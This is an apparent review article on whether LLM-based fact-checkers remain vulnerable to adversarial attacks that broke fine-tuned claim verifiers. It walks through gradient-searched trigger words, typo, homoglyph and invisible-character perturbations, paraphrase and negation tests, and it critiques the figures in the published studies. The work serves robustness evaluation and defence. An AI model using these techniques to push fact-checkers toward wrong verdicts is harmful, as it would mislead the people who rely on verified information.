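# Do language model fact-checkers still fail on the attacks that broke fine-tuned claim verifiers?

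## What claim verifiers do and how fine-tuned ones were broken

Automated fact-checking uses software to determine whether statements of fact are true. Its central part is the claim verifier, which takes a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers mostly built verifiers by training neural networks on many thousands of labelled examples, and they found that small changes to a claim (a negation, a rewording, one stray word) could turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Much fact-checking software now relies on large language models of the kind behind ChatGPT, which follow written instructions and need no training for the task. We need to test how many of the old weaknesses these models share, and the newer experiments only make sense when compared with the original attacks and their results.

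### The task and its datasets

Wikipedia describes *Bullitt* as "a 1968 American action thriller film directed by Peter Yates" and names Philip D'Antoni as its producer. Given that sentence as evidence, a claim verifier should label the claim that Yates directed the film "supported" and the claim that D'Antoni directed it "refuted". It should label the claim that the film made a profit "not enough information", because the sentence gives no financial information.

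*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced these three verdicts along with a dataset of 185,445 claims, also called FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping one entity or relation for another, or making them broader or narrower. Other annotators, who knew the page but not the original sentence, chose a verdict and marked the Wikipedia sentences they judged sufficient to justify it, known as gold evidence. About 17% of the claims need more than one sentence of evidence. The FEVER score gives credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if the system also returns a complete set of gold evidence, so a system can lose points for failing to find the evidence even when its verdict is right.

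The distinction between "refuted" and "not enough information" is partly a convention. Thorne and colleagues advised that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", since a person may hold two citizenships. A film may also have two directors, yet the claim about D'Antoni counts as refuted. Some apparent errors between these two labels will therefore be disagreements about the convention.

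FEVER's claims are also artificial. In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, and paired them with questions and answers drawn from the web. They added a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, give the example of the American politician Morgan Griffith's 2020 statement that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Gross emissions did fall from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to about 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The organisers enlarged the dataset to 5,783 claims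 for the 2024 contest.

### Fine-tuned, prompted and search-enabled verifiers

A fine-tuned verifier is a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, small by present standards, that has been trained further on labelled pairs of claims and evidence. Some early systems were purpose-built networks trained on the same pairs. They are grouped here with the fine-tuned verifiers because they also learned the task from FEVER's examples and could pick up its quirks. A prompted verifier is a general language model instructed to check a claim against the evidence it is given, with no training for the task. A search-enabled verifier is a prompted verifier that first retrieves its own evidence from a document store or the web.

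The field was still moving to generative models in 2024. In that year's AVeriTeC contest, twelve of the fifteen systems whose teams described them used a generative language model such as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 to decide the verdict, and three used a BERT-type model. Those three finished twelfth, thirteenth and sixteenth. The organizers of the 2025 contest asked for systems built only on open language models, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 199 papers on the subject.

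Evidence makes a large difference to such models. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, GPT-4o reached 53.2% accuracy without evidence, while InFact, which uses the same model with a document store, reached 72.4%. Journalists mostly choose false claims to investigate, so 61% of the development claims carry the verdict "refuted", and always giving that verdict would have scored higher than GPT-4o did without evidence. Searching for evidence can also give away the answer. After the 2024 contest, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that the document store they had supplied contained the fact-checkers' own articles on some of the claims, and a system that retrieves such an article can copy its verdict.

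### The early attacks

A verifier trained on FEVER can do surprisingly well with no evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone, and it chose the right one of three verdicts 61.7% of the time, against 33.3% for always choosing the same one. Negation words were a strong clue, since 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data were in refuted claims. FEVER's makers had noticed that annotators struggled to do more than insert "not" and had redesigned the annotation screen to discourage it, evidently without full success. A feature like negation, which predicts the right verdict on a benchmark without the checking that the task is meant to require, is a shortcut. To remove it, Schuster and colleagues wrote mirror-image pairs of claims and evidence, so that the right verdict on a claim depended on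 the evidence. For example, Wikipedia's evidence refutes "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", but an invented sentence saying that he played only for the Giants supports it. A BERT verifier trained with evidence fell from 86.2% accuracy on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new pairs, where random guessing would get 50%.

The evidence did help on FEVER itself. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence added. Large language models can also bypass the evidence by reproducing an answer from their training data.

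Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), wrote 61 rules to reword claims that matched FEVER's most common sentence patterns, so that "X is a Y" became "There exists a Y called X". Some rules also negated the claim. NSMN, the winner of the first FEVER contest in 2018, dropped from 70.3% accuracy on the original claims to 50.4% on the altered ones. Poor evidence retrieval was not the main cause, since ESIM, a simpler network that received gold evidence, dropped from 83.6% to 60.7%. The researchers also tried automatic paraphrases, which looked even more damaging until they checked a sample and judged only 34% of them grammatical and correctly labelled. A "wrong" verdict on a garbled claim is no evidence against a verifier, so any attack that relies on automatic rewriting needs this check.

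In 2019 the FEVER organisers ran a three-phase contest in which teams built claim verifiers, other teams wrote claims to break them, and the builders could then fix their systems. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports that DOMLIN, a BERT-based system, had the best FEVER score on ordinary claims in the building phase, 68.5%, but scored 35.8% on the adversarial claims.

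*DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) describes how one of the attacking teams targeted the reasoning needed to check a claim. The team changed dates, so that "in 2001" became "4 years before 2005", and replaced well-known names with namesakes, such as a different Patrick Stewart. It also wrote multi-hop claims, which a verifier can settle only by combining two or more pieces of evidence. For example, it added a description of the director to a claim that *The Nice Guys* is a 2016 action comedy, so that checking the claim required a second Wikipedia page. In the contest, eight systems averaged 51.6% correct verdicts on the multi-hop claims, but only 31.5% when the right evidence was also required, which suggests that much of the failure came from not finding the second page. On claims with changed dates, the verdict itself was usually wrong, with averages of 34.2% for verdicts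 alone and 27.5% for verdicts with the right evidence.

One attack used a trigger, a short string that pushes a model towards a chosen verdict when added to many different claims. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, searched for single-word triggers against a RoBERTa verifier. The search starts with a placeholder word and computes the gradient of the model's loss for the verdict the attacker wants, which indicates how a small change to the word's numerical representation would change that loss. It then swaps in the vocabulary word that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most, and repeats. Putting "nothing" in front of supported claims cut the model's F1 score on them (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) from .938 to .017. Across the ten strongest triggers for turning "supported" into "refuted", F1 averaged .060.

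Those figures overstate the weakness. Many of the triggers were negation words, and a claim with "nothing" or "nobody" in front of it may have become false. When Atanasova and colleagues made the search also preserve the claim's meaning, as measured by a second model, the average recovered to .702, and even that average includes "never", which alone gave .048. The results suggest that harmless single words did moderate damage to RoBERTa in 2020, while the near-total collapse came from words that changed the claim's meaning.

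### Label-preserving and label-flipping perturbations

The problem with triggers is that the tester doesn't know the correct verdict after the change. A perturbation is a controlled change to a claim or its evidence that tests whether the verifier's verdict changes when it should and only then, so the tester must know the correct verdict in advance. A label-preserving perturbation keeps the correct verdict the same. For example, "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" is as false as the original claim, so the verifier should still answer "refuted". A label-flipping perturbation reverses the correct verdict. "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is true, so the verifier should switch to "supported".

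A verifier needs to pass both tests, because a useless one can pass either alone. A program that always outputs "refuted" gets the reworded *Bullitt* claim right, along with every other label-preserving change to a refuted claim, but it fails whenever a change flips the label. A program that reverses its verdict after any edit handles the label-flipping changes and fails the label-preserving ones. A model that uses the shortcut Schuster and colleagues found, tying "not" to "refuted", will get the negated *Bullitt* claim wrong and the reworded one right.

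Real systems behaved almost like these exaggerated examples. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) tested the four best systems from the 2018 contest separately on label-preserving rewrites and on negations. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell.

| System | Label-preserving rewrites | Simple negations | Complex negations |
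|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 15.4 | 25.7 | 39.3 |
| NSMN | 20.7 | 21.8 | 30.8 |
| UCL | 21.5 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| Athene | 28.3 | 14.6 | 18.2 |

Papelo was the most robust system and Athene the least when tested only on the rewrites, but the order reversed when they were tested only on the negations. Thorne and Vlachos found that Athene answered "supported" to most of the altered claims, while Papelo defaulted to "not enough information", a verdict that was never correct in the negation tests. So the ranking reflects each system's default answer at least as much as any skill with negation.

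### What "attack success rate" measures

Most later studies sum up the damage in an attack success rate, a measure of how often a perturbation produces a wrong verdict. Two formulas go by that name. One is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong:

(claims right before and wrong after) ÷ (claims right before)

The other is the relative fall in accuracy:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before)

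Ten invented claims are enough to separate them.

| Claims | Verdict before the perturbation | Verdict after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right |
| 6 to 8 | right | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | right |

The verifier judged eight of the ten claims correctly before the attack, and three of those verdicts became wrong, so it lost 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%, of its correct verdicts. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, a relative drop of 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. The first figure is three times the second, although both measure the same attack on the same verifier and claims.

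The two measures differ here because the perturbation happened to correct the verdicts on claims 9 and 10. The relative fall in accuracy subtracts such corrections from the number of correct verdicts lost, so it can never exceed the share of correct verdicts lost. The two are equal only when the perturbation corrects no verdicts. The gap is widest for a verifier whose answers are unstable, which matters for language models because their output can vary between runs even without a perturbation.

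Early papers seldom used either formula, but the accuracies they report are enough to calculate the relative fall. For the 2019 rule-based attack, it was 28% for NSMN and 45% for Athene. The share of correct verdicts lost cannot be calculated from overall accuracies, because it depends on how the verdict on each claim changed. FEVER 2.0 used a third measure, potency, which is the average shortfall from a perfect FEVER score multiplied by the share of attack claims that annotators accepted as correct. Potency does not account for how well systems scored before the attack. Thorne and colleagues found that even unaltered FEVER claims had a potency of 43% against their six systems, so an attack with a potency of 50% may have had very little effect.

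*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 38 attacks on claims, from early rule-based attacks to FactEval, a recent benchmark of small edits such as typos. Most of the studies used FEVER data, but the field still had no standard models or metric, and no agreed limit on how much of a claim an attacker may change.

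## Misspellings, synonyms and appended text

The simplest of the old attacks change how a claim is written but are meant to preserve its meaning. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) applied 17 kinds of these edits to 9,999 FEVER claims, split equally among the three verdicts, and left the evidence unchanged. They tested three prompted verifiers, built on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and a BERT model fine-tuned on FEVER. The three prompted models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

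### What FactEval changed

The word-level edits contract "did not" to "didn't" or do the reverse, write numbers as words, shuffle the word order, repeat a word or the opening phrase, break subject-verb agreement, introduce a typo, replace adjectives with synonyms, or spell words phonetically. Another edit appends "and true is true" three times. The character-level edits swap, double, insert or delete letters, or replace them with look-alike characters, such as "ñ" for "n", or with digits and symbols, as in "5candal is a M3xican band". Phonetic spellings, look-alikes and digits each come in two versions, affecting 25% or 50% of the words or characters. There are 20 altered test sets in all.

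Mamta and Cocarascu tested each language model with more than one prompt. The zero-shot prompt defined the three verdicts and gave no examples. The few-shot prompt added six solved examples, two for each verdict. Mistral and Gemma were also tested with a chain-of-thought prompt, which included an instruction to think step by step before answering. Llama was at a disadvantage throughout because the version tested was the base model, which has had no extra training in following instructions.

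Some of the edits change a claim's correct label, although all are supposed to preserve it. In one published example, a letter-swapping edit turned "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" into a claim about 1979. Llama and Gemma answered "refuted", which is right for the new claim but was counted as an error. A synonym edit renamed the film *A Good Day to Die Hard* "A nice Day to Die Hard", and randomly shuffling words can change who did what to whom. Mamta and Cocarascu report no human check of the altered claims. Such a check had found that most of the automatic paraphrases of 2019 were garbled or wrongly labelled. Some of the measured drop in accuracy therefore comes from faulty edits rather than verifier errors.

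### Relative loss and remaining accuracy

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the last two edits, it uses the heavier version. It leaves out few-shot Gemma, whose figures are inconsistent.

| Verifier | Unaltered | Contractions | Synonyms | Typos | Look-alikes | Digits and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.0 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemma, zero-shot | 77.4 | 75.7 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 50.9 |
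| Mistral, zero-shot | 72.7 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 67.0 | 62.6 | 46.6 |
| Llama, zero-shot | 57.4 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Mistral, few-shot | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.2 | 78.2 | 69.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama, few-shot | 66.6 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 59.0 | 51.2 | 38.2 |

Gemma and Mistral lost a smaller share of their accuracy than BERT did. Synonyms reduced BERT's accuracy by about 13% in relative terms and zero-shot Gemma's by about 4%. But BERT started far enough ahead that it still judged 81% of the reworded claims correctly, compared with Gemma's 74%. For someone choosing a verifier for untidy text, accuracy on the altered claims matters more than relative loss. Only the heaviest edits closed the gap. When half the characters could be replaced by digits and symbols, BERT fell to 48.7% and Gemma to 50.9%, on a test where giving the same verdict every time scores 33.3%.

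In the examples that Mamta and Cocarascu discuss, the models often changed their verdict from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information". All three models did so, for instance, when look-alike characters replaced several letters in the false claim that Benjamin Franklin was born in 1790. This is a failure because a person can still read the claim, but it does less harm than calling a false claim true.

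FactEval's "attack success rate" needs decoding. Mamta and Cocarascu describe it as the percentage of adversarial examples that successfully attack the model, which suggests a count of verdicts that went wrong. The numbers are mostly the relative fall in accuracy instead. Typos took zero-shot Llama from 57.43% to 44.22%, and

(57.43 − 44.22) ÷ 57.43 = 23.0%,

while the reported rate is 22.99%. All 60 zero-shot rates lie within 1.4 percentage points of this formula, and most of Llama's match it to the second decimal place, give or take rounding. The share of correct verdicts lost may therefore be larger than the reported rates.

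### Two faults in the figures

BERT's loss on synonyms looks less meaningful because its loss on contractions is almost identical. Contracting can only change claims that contain a phrase such as "did not", and expanding can only change claims that contain a form such as "didn't". Few short claims contain both. Yet BERT scored 81.4% after contractions, 81.8% after expansions and 81.6% after numbers were converted to words. Three edits that change largely different claims should not all lower its score by 12 or 13 points.

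The most likely explanation, though only an inference, is that the original test file differed from all the altered ones in some other way. Formatting is one possibility, since some published examples have lost their capital letters or gained spaces around punctuation, but it is probably not the whole cause. When Mamta and Cocarascu retrained BERT on a mixture of original and altered claims, it never exceeded 79.0% on an altered set, although it still scored 93% to 94% on the originals. Retraining should have fixed a problem caused only by formatting. A difference in the evidence supplied with the altered claims would fit these results better.

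Relative to the contractions baseline, synonyms leave BERT's score almost unchanged (81.36% to 81.35%) and lower zero-shot Gemma's by 1.5 points. These results therefore give no good reason to think that prompted verifiers handle synonyms better than fine-tuned ones. Digits and symbols still lower BERT's score by 33 points and Gemma's by 25 from the same baseline, and these drops are much too large for the choice of baseline to explain.

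The few-shot Gemma column has a different fault. It seems to combine runs with two different baselines. Accuracy is 61.25% on unaltered claims and 49.54% after contractions, a relative fall of 19%, but the reported attack success rate is 7.11%. That rate implies a starting accuracy of about 53.3%, as do the rates for all the other edits listed from contractions to synonyms. Most of the remaining rates fit 61.25%. The column's typo and synonym entries are also identical on every measure, which suggests a copying error.

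The label on the column may be wrong too. Examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of Llama and Mistral, but Gemma's reported accuracy fell from 77.44% to 61.25%. Mamta and Cocarascu also report separate accuracies for claims with and without dates. Gemma's few-shot scores for these two groups, weighted by the number of claims in each, average 77.44%, the same as its zero-shot score in the main results. If the two labels were swapped, the 77.4% in the table above is Gemma's accuracy with six examples in its prompt.

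FactEval's comparisons between groups of people are even weaker evidence. Zero-shot Llama scored 36.6% on claims about Mexicans and 60.9% on claims about Britons, but only 41 claims were about Mexicans, compared with 414 about Britons. The claims also differ in many ways besides nationality. A fair test would change only the nationality in each claim.

### Reasoning and examples in the prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting made Mistral a better verifier without making it more robust. Its accuracy on unaltered claims rose from 72.7% to 81.1%, and it scored higher than with zero-shot prompting on 17 of the 20 altered sets. On typos, its accuracy was 73.5% instead of 67.0%. But it lost a larger share of its accuracy on most edits, and under the heavier digit-and-symbol edits it scored 42.7%, below the zero-shot 46.6%. Gemma's relative losses mostly grew as well, but it is unclear whether chain-of-thought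 prompting raised or lowered its accuracy, because its two results columns may be mislabeled.

Mamta and Cocarascu also tested few-shot Mistral with altered examples in the prompt. For each type of edit, they gave it twelve solved examples, six ordinary and six altered. Accuracy rose on the edits that had done the most damage, from 51.7% to 64.2% with lighter use of digits and symbols, from 43.0% to 51.1% with heavier use, and from 59.9% to 69.0% on shuffled words. It rose a little on letter swaps and look-alikes, and fell on the other 14 sets, usually by a few points at most. The new prompt had twice as many examples as the old one, and there was no comparison prompt with twelve ordinary examples, so it is hard to say how much of the gains or losses came from the altered examples.

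Retraining helped BERT more. Its accuracy on the heavier digit and symbol edits rose from 48.7% to 77.1%, and it lost only about a point on unaltered claims. Its accuracy on letter swaps did not improve. A team that knows which edits to expect can thus repair a fine-tuned verifier against some of them with little loss of accuracy on unaltered claims.

### Spelling noise on newer models

No comparable test of misspelled claims has turned up for the leading commercial models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

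Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with up to 13 billion parameters. Their typos imitate slips to a neighbouring key on real keyboard layouts and do not alter numbers, which avoids errors like FactEval's change of 1997 to 1979. In one task, natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a claim against gold evidence. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' average score on this task barely changed, and even with seven for every ten, the OLMo models lost less than ten points. Scores in mathematics fell more, with Qwen dropping from around 40% to around 27% at the highest typo rate. The models also coped better with these realistic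 typos than with random letter changes, so FactEval's random edits may overstate the harm from ordinary typos.

Heavy corruption is a different matter because language models receive text as tokens, chunks that are often whole words, and an odd character inside a familiar word breaks it into unfamiliar pieces. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, separated this effect from the noise by feeding models clean school mathematics problems one character per token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped only from 95.6% to 93.0%, but that of Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in FactEval, dropped from 82.8% to 69.6%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%. FactEval may therefore have partly measured a weakness of small models that larger ones mostly don't have.

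Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible characters after every visible one. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 94.4% of the problems without the insertions, 88.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and 70.6% with three. The smaller Qwen3-30B solved 95.6%, 57.5% and 2.2% under the same conditions. Telling it to remove the noise first raised its score with one insertion to 72.8%. For a company running a verifier, it is easier to strip invisible characters with ordinary software before the claim reaches the model.

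Look-alike characters may be harder to clean up completely. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular language models recognise many of them and recover the original characters, but miss some. In one case, Gemini failed to identify a substitute for the digit 7 that people read easily. The researchers were looking for characters that models would miss, so the example shows that gaps exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. For a fact-checker, a misread digit could matter more than several misread letters.

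Scale seems to help with ordinary misspellings too. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises earlier tests in which GPT-4 was the most resilient of the models compared and came close to human performance. Verifiers that search the web also appear hard to fool with such edits. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that older claim attacks failed to carry over to these verifiers.

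### Plain paraphrase

FactEval replaces single adjectives, whereas Wu, Ho and colleagues (October 2026) reworded whole claims and tested much newer models in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* They had 11 open models check scientific claims against a table or figure from a paper. The models came from five families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, and had between 2 and 38 billion parameters. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the claims as a researcher might ask it to, to fix the grammar, improve the flow, match a conference's style, persuade reviewers or sound more cautious.

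The verdicts were mostly stable. No model's F1 score fell by more than 0.034 under any rewriting, and few of the changes were statistically significant. By contrast, the rule-based rewordings that Thorne and Vlachos tried in 2019 greatly lowered the accuracy of several early FEVER systems. The claims and evidence differ too much for a direct comparison, but plain rewording no longer looks like a reliable way to break a verifier.

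A verifier can also be stable because it ignores the evidence. Wu and colleagues tested for this by pairing each claim with its original evidence, which supports it, and an altered version, which refutes it. A model passes only if it gets both right. InternVL3-2B passed on 4% of claims because it called most claims supported whatever the evidence, so its stability under paraphrase doesn't show that it is robust. The clearest sign of damage among the stronger models was in Gemma 4 31B, one of the best, which passed on 61.0% of the original claims and 55.7% of the cautious rewrites.

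Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per claim and used the share of "supported" verdicts as a measure of confidence. When the evidence refuted the claim, cautious rewriting raised that share by 2 to 9 percentage points in all 11 models. Adding a single cautious word, such as "approximately", raised it by 1 to 4 points. These shifts seldom changed the verdict because most of the shares were already close to 0 or 100%, but a shift of the same size could decide the verdict on a claim where a model was evenly split.

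Some of this shift may be reasonable, because "roughly 30%" is a weaker claim than "30%" and easier to support. Wu and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they removed rewrites with a hedge in front of a number or comparison, but such a filter cannot catch every change in meaning. Four researchers judged a sample of 282 altered claims and considered 81.8% consistent with the originals, though they often disagreed about which ones had changed in meaning. The rewrites were not designed to deceive, so the results do not cover paraphrases chosen to fool a verifier.

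### Appended text and triggers

FactEval adds the phrase "and true is true" to claims to test whether irrelevant words distract a verifier, and most of the models were hardly affected. Zero-shot Gemma scored 74.1% with the phrase and 75.7% after the contractions edit, while BERT scored 80.3% and 81.4%. Zero-shot Mistral lost somewhat more, ending at 66.5%, but few-shot Llama fell from 66.6% on unaltered claims to 41.2%. Mamta and Cocarascu suggest that the phrase disrupted the pattern Llama had picked up from the examples in its prompt, which is plausible because a base model relies on continuing patterns. The edit was really disruptive only for Llama, although a 2025 survey of attacks by Liu and colleagues lists it among the especially disruptive ones for both older and newer verifiers.

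Unlike the triggers in the 2020 attack on RoBERTa, the phrase was neither optimised nor designed to produce a particular verdict, so its modest effect is weak evidence about what an optimised string might do.

There are good reasons to doubt that the old triggers would work on a prompted verifier. The search for them used gradients from one model, RoBERTa. Another model splits text into different tokens, represents the same word with different numbers and has learned different associations from different data, so a string that strongly affects RoBERTa may have little effect on Gemma. A trigger is more likely to transfer when both models share the weakness behind it. For instance, two verifiers trained on FEVER could both have learned to associate negation words with "refuted", but a prompted verifier has not been trained on the task and so could not have learned that association from it.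 And if adding a word like "nobody" changes a prompted verifier's verdict, the new verdict may be correct.

Evidence from other tasks also suggests that transfer is unreliable. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) cites a study in which strings optimised to defeat models' safety training transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. Transfer between question sets is easier on the same model. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), triggers tuned on one question set with GPT-3.5 carried over to two others, but they targeted the model's stated confidence, and the task was question answering.

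There appears to be no published test of whether trigger words that fool a fine-tuned verifier also fool a prompted one. The closest work is softlab-unimore's *FactFlip*, a code release for testing trigger words on both a fine-tuned RoBERTa and a prompted model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The code page gives no success rates. The code also ranks trigger words separately for each model, so a word chosen for its effect on Qwen would reveal a weakness in Qwen without showing that RoBERTa's triggers transfer to it.

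## Negation and antonyms

Fine-tuned verifiers often gave the wrong verdict when a tester added "not" to a claim, partly because they had learned from FEVER to associate "not" with "refuted". Small prompted verifiers show a similar bias.

### The right verdict for each kind of change

A tester can alter the claim "The museum raised its entry fee in 2019" by inserting "not", replacing "raised" with its antonym "lowered", or adding two negations that cancel out. The table gives the correct verdicts for three invented pieces of evidence.

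| Claim | Evidence: the museum raised its fee in March 2019 and made no other change that year | Evidence: the fee stayed the same throughout 2019 | Evidence: the museum opened in 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum raised its fee in 2019 | supported | refuted | not enough information |
| The museum did not raise its fee in 2019 | refuted | supported | not enough information |
| The museum lowered its fee in 2019 | refuted | refuted | not enough information |
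| It is not true that the museum did not raise its fee in 2019 | supported | refuted | not enough information |

Replacing a word with its antonym does not always reverse a claim's verdict. If a fee stayed the same, "the fee was raised" and "the fee was lowered" are both refuted, while "the fee was not raised" is supported. Some antonyms, such as "alive" and "dead", leave no middle ground, but many do. A test that assumes an antonym always reverses the verdict will count some right answers as errors.

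When the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim, none of the changes should affect the verdict. Adding "not" therefore flips the correct label only for claims that the evidence settles. A verifier that treats "not" as a sign of falsehood will wrongly answer "refuted" when the evidence gives only the museum's opening date.

Double negations need care too, because many of the natural ones don't cancel out. For example, "not uncommon" is weaker than "common". The phrase "it is not true that" is clumsy but safer for testing.

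The position of "not" matters in claims that join two statements, such as some in *FactKG* (2023), a dataset of claims to check against a database of linked facts. Negating either half of a supported claim makes it false, because both halves must be true. Negating half of a refuted claim makes it true only if that half was wrong. For example, "*Bullitt* is a 1968 film directed by Philip D'Antoni" is false, and "*Bullitt* is a 1968 film not directed by Philip D'Antoni" is true, but "*Bullitt* is not a 1968 film and Philip D'Antoni directed it" is still false.

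### Scoring claims in pairs

Suppose a verifier judges 90 of 100 plain claims correctly and 80 of their negations. It has made 10 errors on the plain claims and 20 on the negations. If the 10 all fall in pairs where the negation also went wrong, only 20 pairs contain an error, and the verifier is right on both members of the other 80. If no pair contains two errors, 30 pairs contain one, and it is right on both members of only 70. In general, for accuracies *a* and *b*,

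*a* + *b* − 1 ≤ share of pairs with both verdicts right ≤ the smaller of *a* and *b*,

with zero as the lower limit if *a* + *b* − 1 is negative. The separate accuracies don't reveal where in that range a verifier falls, so a study has to score the pairs themselves.

Consistency is a looser standard that requires only that the two verdicts be compatible. A verifier that gets both wrong, calling a true claim refuted and its negation supported, is still consistent. The verifier above could be consistent on anywhere from 70 to 90 pairs. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites an example of inconsistency in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

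Anyone running a verifier can find errors without an answer key by submitting each claim with its negation and setting aside pairs that come back both "supported" or both "refuted". *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes a version of this check in which the probabilities of a fact and its negation should add up to one. A model that gives every statement a probability of 50% would pass, so passing does not show that a verifier is accurate.

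Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, measured the accuracy and consistency of models checking facts against a supplied context. Their "negations" replace the object of a fact with a different one, without using the word "not". Before any extra training, Llama 2 13B had 90% accuracy and 81% consistency on facts from the knowledge base Freebase, while Llama 2 7B had 71% accuracy and 44% consistency on facts from another knowledge base, NELL.

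Those consistency scores are almost as low as the accuracies allow. If each accuracy is an average over both statements in the pairs, consistency cannot fall below 80% in the first case or 42% in the second. The models therefore almost never got both statements in a pair wrong, and nearly all their errors came from giving the same verdict to two incompatible statements. By the same arithmetic, Llama 2 7B judged both statements correctly in only about 43% of the NELL pairs, despite its 71% accuracy.

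### Questions with "not" in them

Two studies from 2026 examine what happens inside a model when a prompt contains "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks, so that "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" An automated judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected 17% of the pairs, mostly because "never" introduced a reference to time, leaving 105,048. Eight models answered the two versions separately. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model that answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

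| Model | Average | PopQA (facts from memory) | PhantomWiki (text supplied) | SynthWorlds (text supplied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 59.2 | 33.6 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6 | 41.9 | 49.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4 | 31.8 | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1 | 44.6 | 36.7 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 | 56.7 | 73.2 | 67.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0 | 43.8 | 34.7 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 | 44.7 | 60.9 | 68.4 |
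| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 65.1 |

The averages for Llama and OLMo cover four benchmarks, because these models cannot process the images in the other two. When models did change their answer, the new answer was almost always the same kind of thing as the old one, such as a different city.

These rates probably overstate how often the models would misread a negated claim. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of India, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. The claim "New Delhi is not the capital of India" is an ordinary false statement, so there is no similar reason to ignore its "not".

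Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, though the strength of this link varied among the six open models. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" through four of them, mainly Gemma 3 12B. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later positions, and units called neurons then transform the information at each position.

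In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the effect of "not" passes first to "the capital of", the words that name the kind of answer, and then to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. There it shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question. Removing that shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where Gemma had successfully changed it. After the shift, some attention heads draw less on "Spain", which weakens "Madrid". Others keep the category of cities active, and certain neurons promote a favoured alternative such as "Paris".

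A model's usual choice under negation depends little on which answer it has to avoid. If that choice is "Paris", the model will find it harder to answer "What is not the capital of France?" correctly. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when the original answer was not its usual choice under negation, but in only 34.2% when it was.

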